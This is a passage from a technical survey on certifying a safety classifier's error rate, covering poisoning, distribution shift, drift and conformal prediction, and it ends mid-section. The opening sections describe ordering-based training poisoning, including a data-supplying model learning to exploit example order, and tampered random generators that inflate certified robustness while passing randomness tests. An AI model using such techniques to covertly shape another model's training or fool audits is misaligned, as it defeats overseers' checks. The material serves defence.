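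LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, argues that the order of training examples can carry information that none of the examples contains. LeDoux trained a small transformer on modular arithmetic, using 0.3% of all possible problems. When the examples were reshuffled for each pass, test accuracy was 0.30% after 5,000 passes. Two fixed orders, one of them chosen at random, each led to 99.5% accuracy within 660 passes. A third fixed order, designed to be harmful, prevented learning altogether. Auditing the examples would reveal no difference between these runs.

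LeDoux worries most about one model choosing training data for another. If the first model is rewarded when the second learns quickly, it may come to use the order of the data without anyone intending it. However, the evidence that order can be used this way in large models is limited to a single-author preprint on one task, whose cyclic structure makes almost any fixed order useful. In a smaller version of the task with 26.5% of the problems available for training, random order also worked, and fixed orders were only about 9% to 32% faster.

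A more limited attack had a much smaller effect. In *Let the Neurons Die*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tried to make parts of a network permanently inactive by choosing which images of handwritten digits it saw first. Placing 100 selected images ahead of the rest of the 60,000 reduced accuracy after five passes through the data from 95.93% to 95.04%. They call the effect modest. They ran each setting only once, and placing 20 images first did more lasting damage than placing 50, which suggests that chance explains part of the differences. The result is compatible with that of Shumailov and colleagues, because their attacker controlled the order throughout training.

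### Tampered random numbers

Many defences against poisoning, including bagging, added noise, private training and the reusable holdout, depend on random numbers, as does the operator's draw of held-out examples. If a faulty generator always produced numbers in the lower half of its range, the held-out file would come entirely from the first half of the log and give no information about the second.

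Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, attacked randomised smoothing, a method for certifying predictions against changes to the input. The method adds random noise to many copies of an image and counts how often the classifier gives each answer. If there are two classes and the most common answer has probability p, no change smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p) can alter the smoothed prediction, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. This certified radius is 1.28σ at p = 90% and 2.33σ at p = 99%. Noise with the wrong distribution can raise p and make the prediction look more robust than it is.

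Dahiya and colleagues altered a widely used random-number generator so that its noise was lopsided or had the wrong spread. In the most extreme version, all the noise was positive, and the certified radius was up to 81 times its correct value. That ratio probably comes from an image whose correct radius was almost zero, but 28% of images had a radius at least 1.5 times the correct value.

The abstract reports the 81-fold figure and claims that the attack passes the randomness tests of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), but these results come from different versions of the attack. The 81-fold version failed several of these tests on streams of a million bits. The two versions hardest to detect overstated the radius by factors of at most 18 and 6, and passed the most sensitive tests only on streams of up to about 100,000 bits. On a million bits, they passed a simple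 count of ones and zeros in about 300 of 1,000 trials, where NIST expects at least 980.

The tests can still miss an attack if the operator uses short streams, and NIST's recommended minimum for three of the most sensitive tests is only 100 bits. Dahiya and colleagues also tested the noise for normality, using 5,000 values. That test caught the 18-fold version, but the 6-fold version passed at NIST's usual threshold. They recommend testing the distribution the application uses, on samples of about 100,000 values, and inspecting the generator's design and code.

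### A procedure for a secure draw

An operator should first fix the sampling frame, the list of requests from which the sample is drawn. The operator closes the log for the period, publishes a cryptographic hash of it, and only then draws the sample. Nobody can then add requests in response to the sampling, so the ordinary sample sizes apply again. The hash also makes later changes to the log detectable. Fixing the frame does not remove requests that an attacker sent before the log closed, or stop an insider from deleting requests before the operator calculates the hash.

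The next threat is an employee who repeats the draw until the measured error looks good. If the frame is fixed and the employee tries 1,000 seeds listed in advance, a union bound gives a margin of 2.23 points and limits the true error to 4.23%. A 32-bit seed allows about 4.3 billion draws, and the same calculation limits the true error to 5.55% even if the employee tries them all. Both limits assume that each seed would give a fair draw on its own.

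The operator can avoid this penalty by committing to a seed: publishing a hash of it before the log closes and revealing the seed afterwards. The employee can then no longer change it. However, whoever chose the seed knows, while the log is still open, which positions it will pick. Public randomness from an event after the log closes, such as a national lottery draw named in advance, solves this problem. The operator should also publish in advance the rule that turns the lottery numbers into a seed, because choosing among many rules helps a cheat as much as choosing among many seeds.

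LeDoux recommends that an independent process, outside the control of any model that supplies the data, randomise the order of training data. The operator should use a new order in each pass and shuffle as late as possible, because the attacker described by Shumailov and colleagues could undo a shuffle done before the data reached it. Shuffling does not protect against poisoned content. When Li and colleagues added 200 synthetic images with a single label to the original 60,000, accuracy fell to about 86% to 88% in most cases, even though the learner shuffled all the images.

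A log lets someone else check these steps. It should contain the hash of the frame, the seed, the generator version, the positions drawn and the order in which batches reached the model. Software generators are deterministic, so an independent implementation run with the same seed should produce identical numbers. This check would expose even a single altered bit, which statistical tests can miss, unless the second implementation has the same fault. It would also expose a changed training order if the operator recorded the order at the point where the model received the data.

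If an operator cannot close its log before sampling, its only remaining option is to enlarge the sample. With a reservoir of 10,000 requests and an adversary who watches it, the limit on the classifier's error over the stream is 2% + 2.72% = 4.72%. Reducing the 2.72-point margin back to 1.22 points takes about 49,000 labelled requests. A larger sample does not help against somebody who can replace a fixed share of it.

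## Bounding the error when deployment data differ from the sample

Even a random sample measures error only on the traffic it was drawn from. If the operator drew its 10,000 requests in one country and then launches the service in another, the classifier's error rate may be higher there, and nothing in the held-out file would show it. In the simplest case, the difference between the two distributions stays fixed over time.

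### Adding the total variation distance

Let P be the distribution that the operator sampled and Q the one that the classifier meets in use, both over requests together with their correct labels. Let A be the set of labelled requests on which the classifier errs. Its true error is P(A) in the old traffic and Q(A) in the new. Since A is an event, its probabilities under P and Q differ by at most their total variation distance, TV(P, Q). Therefore

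Q(A) ≤ P(A) + TV(P, Q).

If the distance between the old and new traffic is 5%, the limit on the classifier's error rises from 3.22% to 8.22%. A limit that holds for every shift of this size could not be much lower. Suppose 5% of the new traffic is in a language that the old traffic did not contain, and the rest is unchanged. If the classifier errs on every request in that language, its error could be as high as 0.95 × 3.22% + 5% = 8.06%.

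*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives a similar bound but uses the L1 distance, which is twice the total variation distance and would add 10 points here. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) adds the total variation distance only once. Both bounds use the distance between the inputs alone and add a separate term for differences in labelling. An operator that changes its policy on what counts as unsafe needs that term even if the requests stay the same.

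Finding out that the distance is 5% is the hard part, because two samples of 10,000 long requests will have hardly any requests in common, even if they come from the same distribution. Comparing their frequencies directly would give a distance close to 100% when the true distance is 0.

Better estimators do not, in general, make the distance between P and Q practical to estimate from samples. Suppose each request has 100 yes-or-no features. P gives all 2¹⁰⁰ combinations equal probability, while Q gives equal probability to a secret half of them and none to the rest. The distance is 50%, but samples from P and Q look alike until combinations start to repeat, after about 2⁵⁰ (10¹⁵) requests. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) point out in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* that testing whether two distributions are close takes a number of examples exponential in the dimension,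 even in simple cases.

An operator with a realistic sample can show that the distance is large. If a rule fixed in advance picks out 60% of new requests and 45% of old ones, the distance is at least 15 percentage points, apart from sampling error. Failing to find such a rule does not show that the distance is small.

### Measuring only the differences that matter to a class of models

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues replaced the total variation distance with one that depends on the class of models. Take any two models in the class and compare how often they disagree in the old traffic and in the new. The discrepancy is the largest difference between these two rates for any pair. The bound also uses the joint error, which is the smallest sum of old and new error rates that any single model in the class achieves. Let h be the operator's classifier and h* the model with that smallest sum:

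1. If h errs on a new request, either h* also errs or the two disagree. The new error of h is therefore at most the new error of h* plus their rate of disagreement.
2. That rate is at most their rate of disagreement in the old traffic plus the discrepancy.
3. Whenever h and h* disagree in the old traffic, one of them errs, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their old errors.

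The error in use is therefore at most the sum of the old error of h, the discrepancy and the joint error. If the discrepancy is 2 points and h* errs on 2% of requests in each country, the joint error is 4% and the limit is 3.22% + 2% + 4% = 9.22%.

Unlike the total variation distance, the discrepancy can be estimated from a manageable number of unlabelled requests. The operator trains a second classifier to tell old requests from new ones, choosing only among classifiers that flag the requests on which some pair of models disagrees. If the best one errs on 48% of the old requests and 47% of the new, the discrepancy between the two samples is 100% − 95% = 5 points. Finding the best one usually takes too much computing time, so Ben-David and colleagues used approximations. An approximate search can miss a large discrepancy, which makes the resulting limit too low.

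For a class of VC dimension 10, the published formula adds 56.8 percentage points to the error bound for sampling error when there are 10,000 unlabelled requests from each country. Reducing this to 5 points takes about 2 million requests from each.

Many methods for neural networks try to shrink the discrepancy by learning features that look the same in both distributions. Zhao, Tachet Des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation*, showed with a counterexample that matching features and a low error on the old data do not guarantee a low error on the new data. In an extreme case, half the requests in both the old and new data are unsafe. The network gives old safe requests the same features as new unsafe ones, and old unsafe requests the same features as new safe ones. The features then match perfectly, but a classifier that is right on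 every old request is wrong on every new one.

### Why unlabelled data are not enough

The joint error depends on the correct labels in the new traffic. Suppose the two countries have different laws on selling knives, and 3% of requests in each country are about a sale that is legal in only one of them. Any model that treats these requests the same way in both countries is wrong about them in one, so the joint error is at least 3%. The unlabelled requests would look the same even if the laws agreed. Stavropoulos (2026) also notes in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* that the joint error cannot generally be estimated without labels from the new distribution.

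A small discrepancy and a small joint error are together enough to bound the error on deployment data. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that neither condition can be replaced by assuming covariate shift, which means that the mix of inputs changes but the rule for labelling each input does not. Covariate shift with only one of the two conditions is not enough, whatever algorithm the learner uses.

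Request lengths can illustrate their construction for a small discrepancy. Suppose the old traffic contains only requests with an odd number of characters, all safe, and the new traffic contains only even lengths. Each model classifies requests by a threshold on length. Any range of lengths contains nearly the same share of old and new traffic, so the discrepancy is tiny. The labelling rule never changes, but no length occurs in both old and new traffic, so the new requests could be all safe or all unsafe. As in the lock-picking example, no learner can do well in both cases. Whatever the sample sizes, in one of the two cases it errs on at least half of new requests with probability at least one half.

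When the joint error is small but the discrepancy is large, the new traffic can concentrate on inputs that were rare before. In that case, the old labels give no information about the new ones, and the same argument applies.

The example of odd and even lengths is artificial, but long requests almost never repeat word for word, so assuming that a repeated request would keep its label gives little information about new requests. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner found that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, although most can be unlabelled.

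Labelling some of the new traffic avoids these difficulties. If the classifier errs on 2% of 1,000 random requests from the new country, its error there is at most 5.87% with 95% confidence, and this requires no assumption about the old country. The new labels can also help in training. Giving them 80% of the total weight cuts the discrepancy and joint error terms in Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues' analysis to a fifth of their size. But a few new examples then dominate the estimate, which widens the sampling margin.

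Where labelling is impossible, Stavropoulos offers a sharper bound. It requires a predictor that disagrees with each model in the class, on the new inputs, no more often than that model errs on the old data. The predictor therefore disagrees with h* at a rate no higher than the old error of h*. Its new error is at most that rate plus the new error of h*, which is at most the joint error, so the bound needs no separate term for the predictor's old error. If nothing has changed between the countries and the best model errs on 2%, the older bound gives 6% for that model and the new one gives 4%. In practice, the learner meets the condition only up to the discrepancy and a small extra error, and it may have to make random choices.

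### Reweighting the sample

Under covariate shift, an operator who knows how the mix of inputs has changed can correct the measured error by weighting each example. The weight is the example's probability in use divided by its probability in the sample. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes the weighted average of the losses as an unbiased estimate of the average loss in use.

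Suppose requests in Spanish make up 2% of the operator's sample and 20% of the new traffic. Each Spanish request gets weight 10, and each of the others gets 80/98, or 0.816. If 20 of the classifier's 200 errors are on Spanish requests, the weighted error is (20 × 10 + 180 × 0.816)/10,000 = 3.47%.

The margin also widens, because 200 requests now carry a fifth of the total weight. The effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares:

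10,000²/(200 × 10² + 9,800 × 0.816²) ≈ 3,770.

Hoeffding's inequality for weighted examples then gives a margin of 1.99 points and a limit of 5.46%. Without reweighting, the operator would have to add the 18-point total variation distance between the two mixes, giving a limit of 21.22%.

The improvement depends on knowing the new share of Spanish requests and on those requests being similar in both countries. If their share is actually 25%, the traffic differs from the mix the operator assumed by 5 percentage points, and the limit becomes 10.46%.

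Weights based on many features at once are much less useful. Suppose the traffic has 100 independent yes-or-no features, and the share of "yes" for each rises from 50% to 60%. Weighting on each feature divides the effective sample size by 1.04, so after weighting on all 100, the 10,000 requests count as only about 200.

Reweighting cannot correct for a group that is absent from the sample. If the file contained no Spanish requests, there would be no Spanish errors to multiply, so the operator would have to label some Spanish requests or assume that the classifier errs on all of them. With Spanish at 20% of traffic, that assumption gives a limit of 0.8 × 3.22% + 20% = 22.6%.

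Reweighting the training data carries another risk. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues give two examples with the same labelled data and the same new inputs. Suppose a model flags every request whose trust score is below a threshold. In the old traffic, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and only requests between 0.7 and 0.9 are safe. The new traffic all lies between 0.9 and 1. Ordinary training sets the threshold at 0.7, because this gives the fewest errors, and the model flags none of the new requests. Training on reweighted data moves the threshold to 1, so the model flags all of them. Reweighting therefore cuts the error from 100% to 0 if the new requests are unsafe, but raises it from 0 to 100% if the labelling rule has changed and they are safe. The operator cannot tell which is the case without labels for the new requests.

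### Distributionally robust training

Distributionally robust training is meant for operators who don't know how the traffic will change. The learner chooses a set of distributions, called the uncertainty set, and minimises the highest average loss across the set. The set usually contains every distribution within some radius of the sample. The guarantee holds only if the new traffic lies within that radius, and operators can't check this from the old sample.

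The bound also depends on how the radius is measured. A common measure is the χ²-divergence, which equals the average squared weight minus 1. It is 1.65 for the change in the share of Spanish requests, so a radius of 1 would exclude that change. A radius of 1.65 includes it, along with every other change of the same size. The worst of these makes inputs the classifier gets wrong more common, and can raise an error rate of R to R + √(1.65R(1 − R)), which takes 3.22% to 25.9%. An operator who knew that only the share of Spanish requests had changed got a limit of 5.46%.

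Another method, conditional value at risk (CVaR), minimises the average loss on the worst part of the sample. Using the worst 10% covers every shift in which no example's weight exceeds 10, and the Spanish shift falls just within that limit. In the worst case, the classifier's errors would become ten times as common, reaching 32.2% of requests. Neither CVaR nor the χ²-divergence covers groups absent from the sample, because both only reweight existing examples.

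With total variation distance and a plain error rate, robust training selects the same classifier as ordinary training, because a radius of 5%, for example, adds 5 points to the worst-case error of every classifier that makes some errors. The other methods can change the result when the loss has more than two values. A large radius then puts more weight on the examples with the highest loss, which may include mislabelled and poisoned ones, and this can lower accuracy on ordinary traffic.

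### Abstaining on unfamiliar requests

A classifier that can refuse to answer needs weaker assumptions about the new inputs. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, give the example of a system that learned to read lung scans before 2019 and then meets patients with COVID-19. Their algorithm, Rejectron, uses labelled old examples and unlabelled new ones:

1. Train a classifier h on the labelled data.
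2. Look for another model in the class that agrees with h on the old inputs but disagrees with it on many of the new ones.
3. Reject every input on which the two disagree.
4. Repeat until no such model remains.

This works if the true labelling rule belongs to the class and has not changed. The true rule agrees with h on nearly all the old inputs. If h made many errors on the new inputs it accepted, the true rule would be the kind of model step 2 searches for, and the algorithm would not have stopped.

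The guarantee limits the sum of the rate of errors on accepted new inputs and the rate of rejections of old inputs. With n examples of each kind, this sum is of order √(d/n), where d is the VC dimension, and no algorithm can do better in general. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the sum is about 3.2% for d = 10 and n = 10,000. The comparable figure without a shift would be 0.1%.

The classifier's rejection rate on new traffic is at most its rate on old traffic plus the total variation distance between the two. If it rejects 3% of old requests and the distance is 5%, it rejects at most 8% of new ones. The distance now affects the limit on how many requests the operator has to send to human reviewers, but not the limit on errors.

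A version of the guarantee holds even if an attacker chooses the new inputs after seeing h. A spammer who finds one error can send the same request thousands of times, and a classifier that rejects inputs without examining the new traffic as a whole would accept every copy. Rejectron examines requests in a batch, so it can detect the repetition. An operator who has to answer immediately could still run Rejectron once a day and review the rejections. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that rejections may fall unevenly on different groups of people.

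The guarantee is much weaker when no model in the class is free of errors. If the best joint model errs on 2% of inputs in both distributions, no learner can in general keep errors and rejections below the order of √2%, or about 14%. Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, give what they describe as the sharpest known guarantee for this case. If the learner may reject a fraction q of old inputs, the rate of accepted errors on new inputs is at most

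(new error of h*) + (old error of h* + lowest old error of any model)/q,

plus a small extra term. With 2% for all three errors, this is 22% if q is 20%, and 10% if q is 50%.

The algorithm looks for combinations of features that take extreme values much more often in the new traffic than in the old, and rejects the inputs responsible. It is far faster than earlier methods for several classes of rules. For rules that list s alternative sets of conditions, the running time is the number of features raised to a power, and that power fell from about √s to (log s)². However, the proof requires the old inputs to follow a known, simple distribution, such as one in which all combinations of yes-or-no features are equally likely, and the operator's traffic does not follow such a distribution.

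### Rejecting a whole deployment

Klivans and colleagues proposed a simpler decision, in which the learner either accepts the new distribution and supplies a classifier or rejects the distribution entirely. With high probability, the classifier must have low error on the new distribution if the learner accepts, and the learner must accept if the old and new inputs have the same distribution. Without the second condition, a learner could satisfy the first by always rejecting.

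The basic method compares moments, which are averages of products of features, between the old and new inputs. It rejects if any differ noticeably, and otherwise fits a polynomial of degree k to the labelled data. The squared difference between two such polynomials is a polynomial of degree at most 2k, so its average depends only on a limited number of moments. If those moments match, two polynomials that are close on the old inputs are also close on the new ones. The same holds for classifiers if polynomials can approximate them closely from above and below.

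The learner therefore doesn't need to estimate the total variation distance, but it may have to check a very large number of moments. The number of products of up to four factors grows from about 1,000 with ten features to about 42 billion with 1,000 features. Klivans and colleagues also prove that for some classes this kind of learning takes far longer than ordinary learning. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) later extended the approach to neural networks. Stavropoulos proved that for linear classifiers with normally distributed inputs, a broad family of algorithms has a running time whose exponent grows at least in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the extra error the learner allows.

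A learner can accept a distribution whose labels do not follow the old rule, and Klivans and colleagues show that the error guarantee must still grow with the joint error. Under the original conditions, the learner must accept if the inputs have exactly the same distribution, but it may reject after any change, even a harmless one. Chandrasekaran and colleagues give a version that must also accept when the total variation distance is small.

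### How well accuracy carries over in practice

The worst case in these theorems may be rare, so measurements on real models are useful. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two families of open language models, OPT and OLMo2, to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The table shows the largest models' accuracy after training on 128 examples from one dataset, SNLI. Guessing would score 50%.

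| Test set | OPT, 30 billion parameters | OLMo2, 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (same distribution) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| HANS | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| PAWS | 49.7% | 69.6% |

OPT and OLMo2 both did well on SNLI, but OPT did no better than guessing on PAWS. OLMo2 scored higher on SNLI and 16 points lower on SciTail. A good result on one shifted test set did not reliably predict a good result on another. Boglioni and colleagues tracked each model through training and removed the part of each score explained by accuracy on the original distribution. The remainders were positively correlated for some pairs of test sets and negatively correlated for others, and the pattern changed with the model. The experiments cover one task and models that are small by current standards, and the test sets may have been in the pretraining data.

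Small changes to a prompt can also lower accuracy. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025), rewording the sentence templates in a grammar task lowered accuracy from 98% to 71%. Typing errors in a task about prices lowered it from 96% to 80%, but longer text in another task lowered it only from 97% to 96%. If no reworded prompt matches an original one, the total variation distance is 100%, and the correction allows accuracy to fall to zero. The grammar task's fall of 27 points is much smaller, but it would still make a limit of 3.22% badly wrong.

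Confidence can also be misleading when the data shift. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) reports measurements of a model at successive stages of training. On familiar data, lower perplexity correlated strongly with better predictions (−0.94). On shifted data, the most accurate version had one of the worst perplexities, so an operator choosing by perplexity would probably have rejected it.

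Agreement between models may be a better guide when there are no labels. In *ODP-Bench* (2025), the rank correlation between performance predicted from agreement and actual performance was 0.926 on artistic versions of familiar images and 0.979 on microscope images of cells. The theory behind this method assumes the models' stated confidence matches their accuracy, but it did not on either dataset. A high rank correlation means the predictions were in nearly the right order, but each could still be many points too high, so agreement cannot replace a bound.

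More accurate models are not necessarily better at recognising unfamiliar inputs. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares 56 image classifiers and finds that detection of unfamiliar images improved with accuracy up to about 76%, the level of a standard model, then became very slightly worse. An operator who relies on abstention should therefore retest how well the system detects unfamiliar inputs after switching to a more accurate classifier.

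## Keeping the guarantee valid while the data drift

A held-out file that matched the operator's traffic in January matches it less well every month, as new topics appear and old ones fade. Adding the latest requests helps only partly, because the older ones still count towards the measured error. The operator has to decide how much past data to use, and needs a way to detect when the classifier has got worse.

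### How far back to look

Suppose a learner trains on the r most recent examples. A larger r reduces the sampling error but brings in examples from an older distribution. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, describe this trade-off for independent examples whose distribution moves by at most Δ from each one to the next. For a class of VC dimension d, and with constants set to 1, the learner should choose r to minimise

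√(d/r) + rΔ.

The sum is smallest at r = (d/(4Δ²))^(1/3), where it equals 3(dΔ/4)^(1/3). For d = 10 and Δ = 0.00001, the best window is about 2,900 examples. Sampling then contributes 5.8 percentage points of error and drift contributes 2.9, for a total of about 9 points. A window of 10,000 would give 13.2 points. An archive of a million examples would not help, because the best window would still be about 2,900.

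Philip Long proved in 1998 that a learner who knows Δ, the drift per example, can reach an error of order (dΔ)^(1/3), and that no learner can do better in general. Because of the cube root, halving the error requires Δ to fall to an eighth of its value. The operator can achieve this by labelling eight times as many requests a week.

For one fixed classifier, the operator can calculate the bound with exact constants. The examples in a window of r examples are on average about r/2 steps old, so drift adds at most rΔ/2 to the held-out bound. With the same Δ, the full file of 10,000 requests limits the classifier's current error to 2% + 1.22% + 5% = 8.22%. If the classifier also errs on 2% of the latest 2,500 requests, using only those lowers the limit to 2% + 2.45% + 1.25% = 5.70%. The operator has to fix the window before looking at the errors, because otherwise it could pick whichever window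 gives the lowest limit.

### Finding the window without knowing the drift

In practice nobody knows Δ. The operator can't measure it directly either, because each distribution in the sequence supplies only one example. Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm instead tests whether doubling the window does any harm:

1. Start with the most recent example, so r = 1.
2. For every model in the class, compare its error rate on the latest r examples with its error rate on the latest 2r. Take the largest difference.
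3. If this is at most 4S(r), where S(r) is a limit on the sampling error in a window of r, double r and repeat step 2.
4. If the difference is larger, or the file has too few examples to double again, stop and train on the latest r.

Doubling the window reduces the sampling error by a known amount and raises the drift error by at most the distance between the two windows. If the difference in step 2 is small, the larger window's bound is therefore at least as good. If the difference is large, at least one of the distributions that generated the latest 2r examples is more than S(r) away from the current one, so the bound for any longer window would contain a drift term at least that large.

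Mazzetto and Upfal prove that the algorithm's error is within a constant factor of the best bound for any window, and that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Without drift, the algorithm uses at least half of the data. It can also use a long window when the distribution moves back and forth but stays close to its current position, whereas a method given only Δ would use a shorter one.

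If the class contains the reverse of each of its models, the learner can carry out step 2 without checking every model separately. It takes the latest 2r examples, flips the labels of the newer half and finds the model with the fewest errors on this altered file. If that model errs on 45% of the file, the largest difference is 50% − 45% = 5 points. Finding the best model can take too much computing time. The algorithm also works with an approximation, but the guarantee is then weaker.

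The theorem needs independent examples and a known formula for S(r), and the published constants are too conservative for a file as small as the operator's. For one fixed classifier at 95% confidence, S(4,096) is about 6.4 points, so the algorithm stops at that window only if the two error rates differ by more than 25.8 points. If the classifier's error had jumped from 2% to 50% exactly 4,096 requests ago, the error rates in the two windows would be about 50% and 26%. That gap of about 24 points is below the threshold, so the algorithm would still double the window. An operator could use a lower threshold, but the proof would no longer apply.

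### Prediction sets with a stated coverage rate

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed, lets a model give several answers and limits how often the correct one is missing. The operator's system could list "safe", "unsafe" or both for each request, and send every request with both labels to a reviewer. For a target coverage of 99%, the standard method works as follows:

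1. For each of the 10,000 held-out requests, calculate a score that is high when the classifier finds the correct label implausible, such as 1 minus the probability it gave to that label.
2. Sort the scores and take the 9,901st smallest as the threshold.
3. For a new request, list every label whose score is at most the threshold.

The method works if the 10,001 requests, including the new one, are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely. I.i.d. examples are always exchangeable. The score of the new request's correct label is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it is among the 9,901 smallest with probability 9,901/10,001, or 99.0%. Under drift, the new request is more likely to have an unusually high score, so this argument fails.

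The guarantee does not require an accurate classifier. A poor one simply lists both labels more often.

### Giving old examples less weight

*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) bounds the loss of coverage when exchangeability fails. The proof is based on swapping the new example with a held-out one. If the swap barely changes the distribution of the scores, treating the two as exchangeable does little harm. For independent examples, the loss of coverage is at most twice the weighted average of the total variation distances between the distribution of each held-out example and that of the new one. The method uses the same weights to calculate the threshold, and older examples can be given smaller weights.

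With Δ = 0.00001, equal weights on the operator's 10,000 requests could lower coverage by up to 10 points, to 89%. If each request has 0.999 times the weight of the next, coverage falls by at most 2 points and stays at or above 97%, but the effective sample size drops from 10,000 to about 2,000. According to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), coverage varies more from one file to another as the effective sample size falls. Very small weights also make the sets larger, and if all weights are zero, the system lists every label.

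The operator must fix the weights without looking at the data. If the data do not drift, the weights do not reduce coverage. Barber and colleagues also prove a sharper version of the guarantee that depends only on how the scores change, so a new topic reduces coverage only slightly if the classifier handles it as well as the old ones. On Australian electricity data, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target for a long stretch, while that of the weighted version stayed close to it. However, the operator can calculate the loss of coverage only by assuming a limit on the drift.

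### Adjusting the level after every label

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, need no such assumption, but they need the correct label after each prediction. Their method aims for a miss rate α by changing the level αₜ that it uses to build the next set:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the set missed the correct label and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers the level, which makes the next sets larger. With α = 1% and a step size γ of 0.005, the value they used in their tests, each miss lowers the level by 0.00495 and each hit raises it by 0.00005.

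If the level falls below zero, the set contains every label and cannot miss, so the level rises again. If the level exceeds 1, the set is empty and always misses, so the level falls. The level therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Each change in the level is γ times the difference between the target and the actual result, so the number of misses in T predictions differs from αT by at most (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/γ, where α₁ is the starting level. If the operator starts at 1%, this is 199. Over 10,000 requests there are at most 100 + 199 = 299 misses, even if an adversary chooses the traffic.

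Choosing γ is difficult because a small step reacts slowly to a change, while a large one makes the sets swing between too small and too large. Even at 0.005, three misses in quick succession take the operator's level from 0.01 to below zero, and the system then lists both labels for about the next 100 requests. In *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, Gibbs and Candès (2022) run several copies of the method with different step sizes and favour those that have done best recently.

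In their first paper, Gibbs and Candès tested the method on predictions of stock market volatility. A version with a fixed level failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive version stayed close to 90% coverage. They chose the four stocks they plotted because the fixed version had clearly failed on them, but the adaptive version did well on all 12 they examined.

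### Why long-run coverage can mislead

The online guarantee applies to average coverage over time, not to any particular request or day. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, point out that uninformative prediction sets can satisfy it. A system that lists both labels for 99 of every 100 requests and no label for the other has 99% coverage. If 2% of requests are unsafe, a system that is wrong about half of them and right about everything else also has 99% coverage.

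*PromptShift-CRC* (2026) adds that the long-run bound is the same for every choice of weights, because it comes entirely from the online update. Good long-run coverage is therefore no evidence that a vendor's way of weighting recent data works. Coverage over short periods is more informative. In synthetic tests, *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) measured coverage over the latest 250 predictions. Its method's coverage stayed near the target after a sudden shift, while the other methods adapted poorly.

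Holding average coverage very close to its target can make individual predictions worse. Over 10,000 requests, sets with exactly 99% coverage each time would typically miss 100 times, give or take 10. A method that keeps the count much closer to 100 has to make some sets too large or too small to do so. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, prove that limiting the deviation to less than order 1/√T must slow the rate at which coverage errors shrink on i.i.d. data, while a looser limit need not. Their method follows ordinary conformal prediction except when it has to depart from it to keep the count within the limit. The original method with a constant step enforces a limit tighter than this threshold, and its coverage keeps fluctuating even if nothing drifts.

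Liang and colleagues add up how far coverage is from its target at each step, so errors in opposite directions don't cancel out. Their algorithm keeps one threshold while coverage looks normal and recalibrates when misses become too frequent or too rare over any recent stretch. If the scores drift by at most Δ per example, the average error in coverage over a long run is of order Δ^(1/3), the same cube root as in the choice of window. For Δ = 0.00001 this is about 2 percentage points, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. No method that sets its threshold from past scores can improve on this rate by more than those factors.

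This result assumes independent examples, and its constants are again very conservative. In a round of predictions that starts near the 10,000th request, the proof's threshold would trigger an alarm only after about 6,200 sets in a row had missed.

### Auditing live traffic

The operator can measure the error again to bound its current value without assuming anything about the drift. At the end of each week, the operator closes the log, draws some of that week's requests at random, has people label them, and applies the held-out bound. Because the draw is random, the bound holds for the whole week's log even if the traffic changed halfway through.

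The table gives the number of labels needed for various limits at 95% confidence, if the audit finds errors on 2% of requests. The columns for 52 weeks use a union bound, so their limits all hold at once with 95% confidence. The last two columns use the tighter relative-entropy inequality.

| Limit on the week's error | Hoeffding, one week | Hoeffding, 52 weeks | Relative entropy, one week | Relative entropy, 52 weeks |
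|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 15,000 | 34,700 | 1,540 | 3,580 |
| 4% | 3,750 | 8,700 | 470 | 1,100 |
| 5% | 1,670 | 3,860 | 250 | 570 |
| 7% | 600 | 1,390 | 110 | 260 |

The tighter inequality is worth using here because it cuts the labels needed for a 4% limit to about 470, roughly an eighth as many as the looser one needs. At one minute per label, that takes about eight hours. Neither figure depends on how many requests the service handles. However, only about nine of the 470 would be unsafe, which is too few to give a useful limit for the unsafe cases alone.

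Each bound describes the week just ended. To apply it to next week, the operator has to add the total variation distance between the two weeks' data distributions or assume that this distance is small.

### Checking at any time

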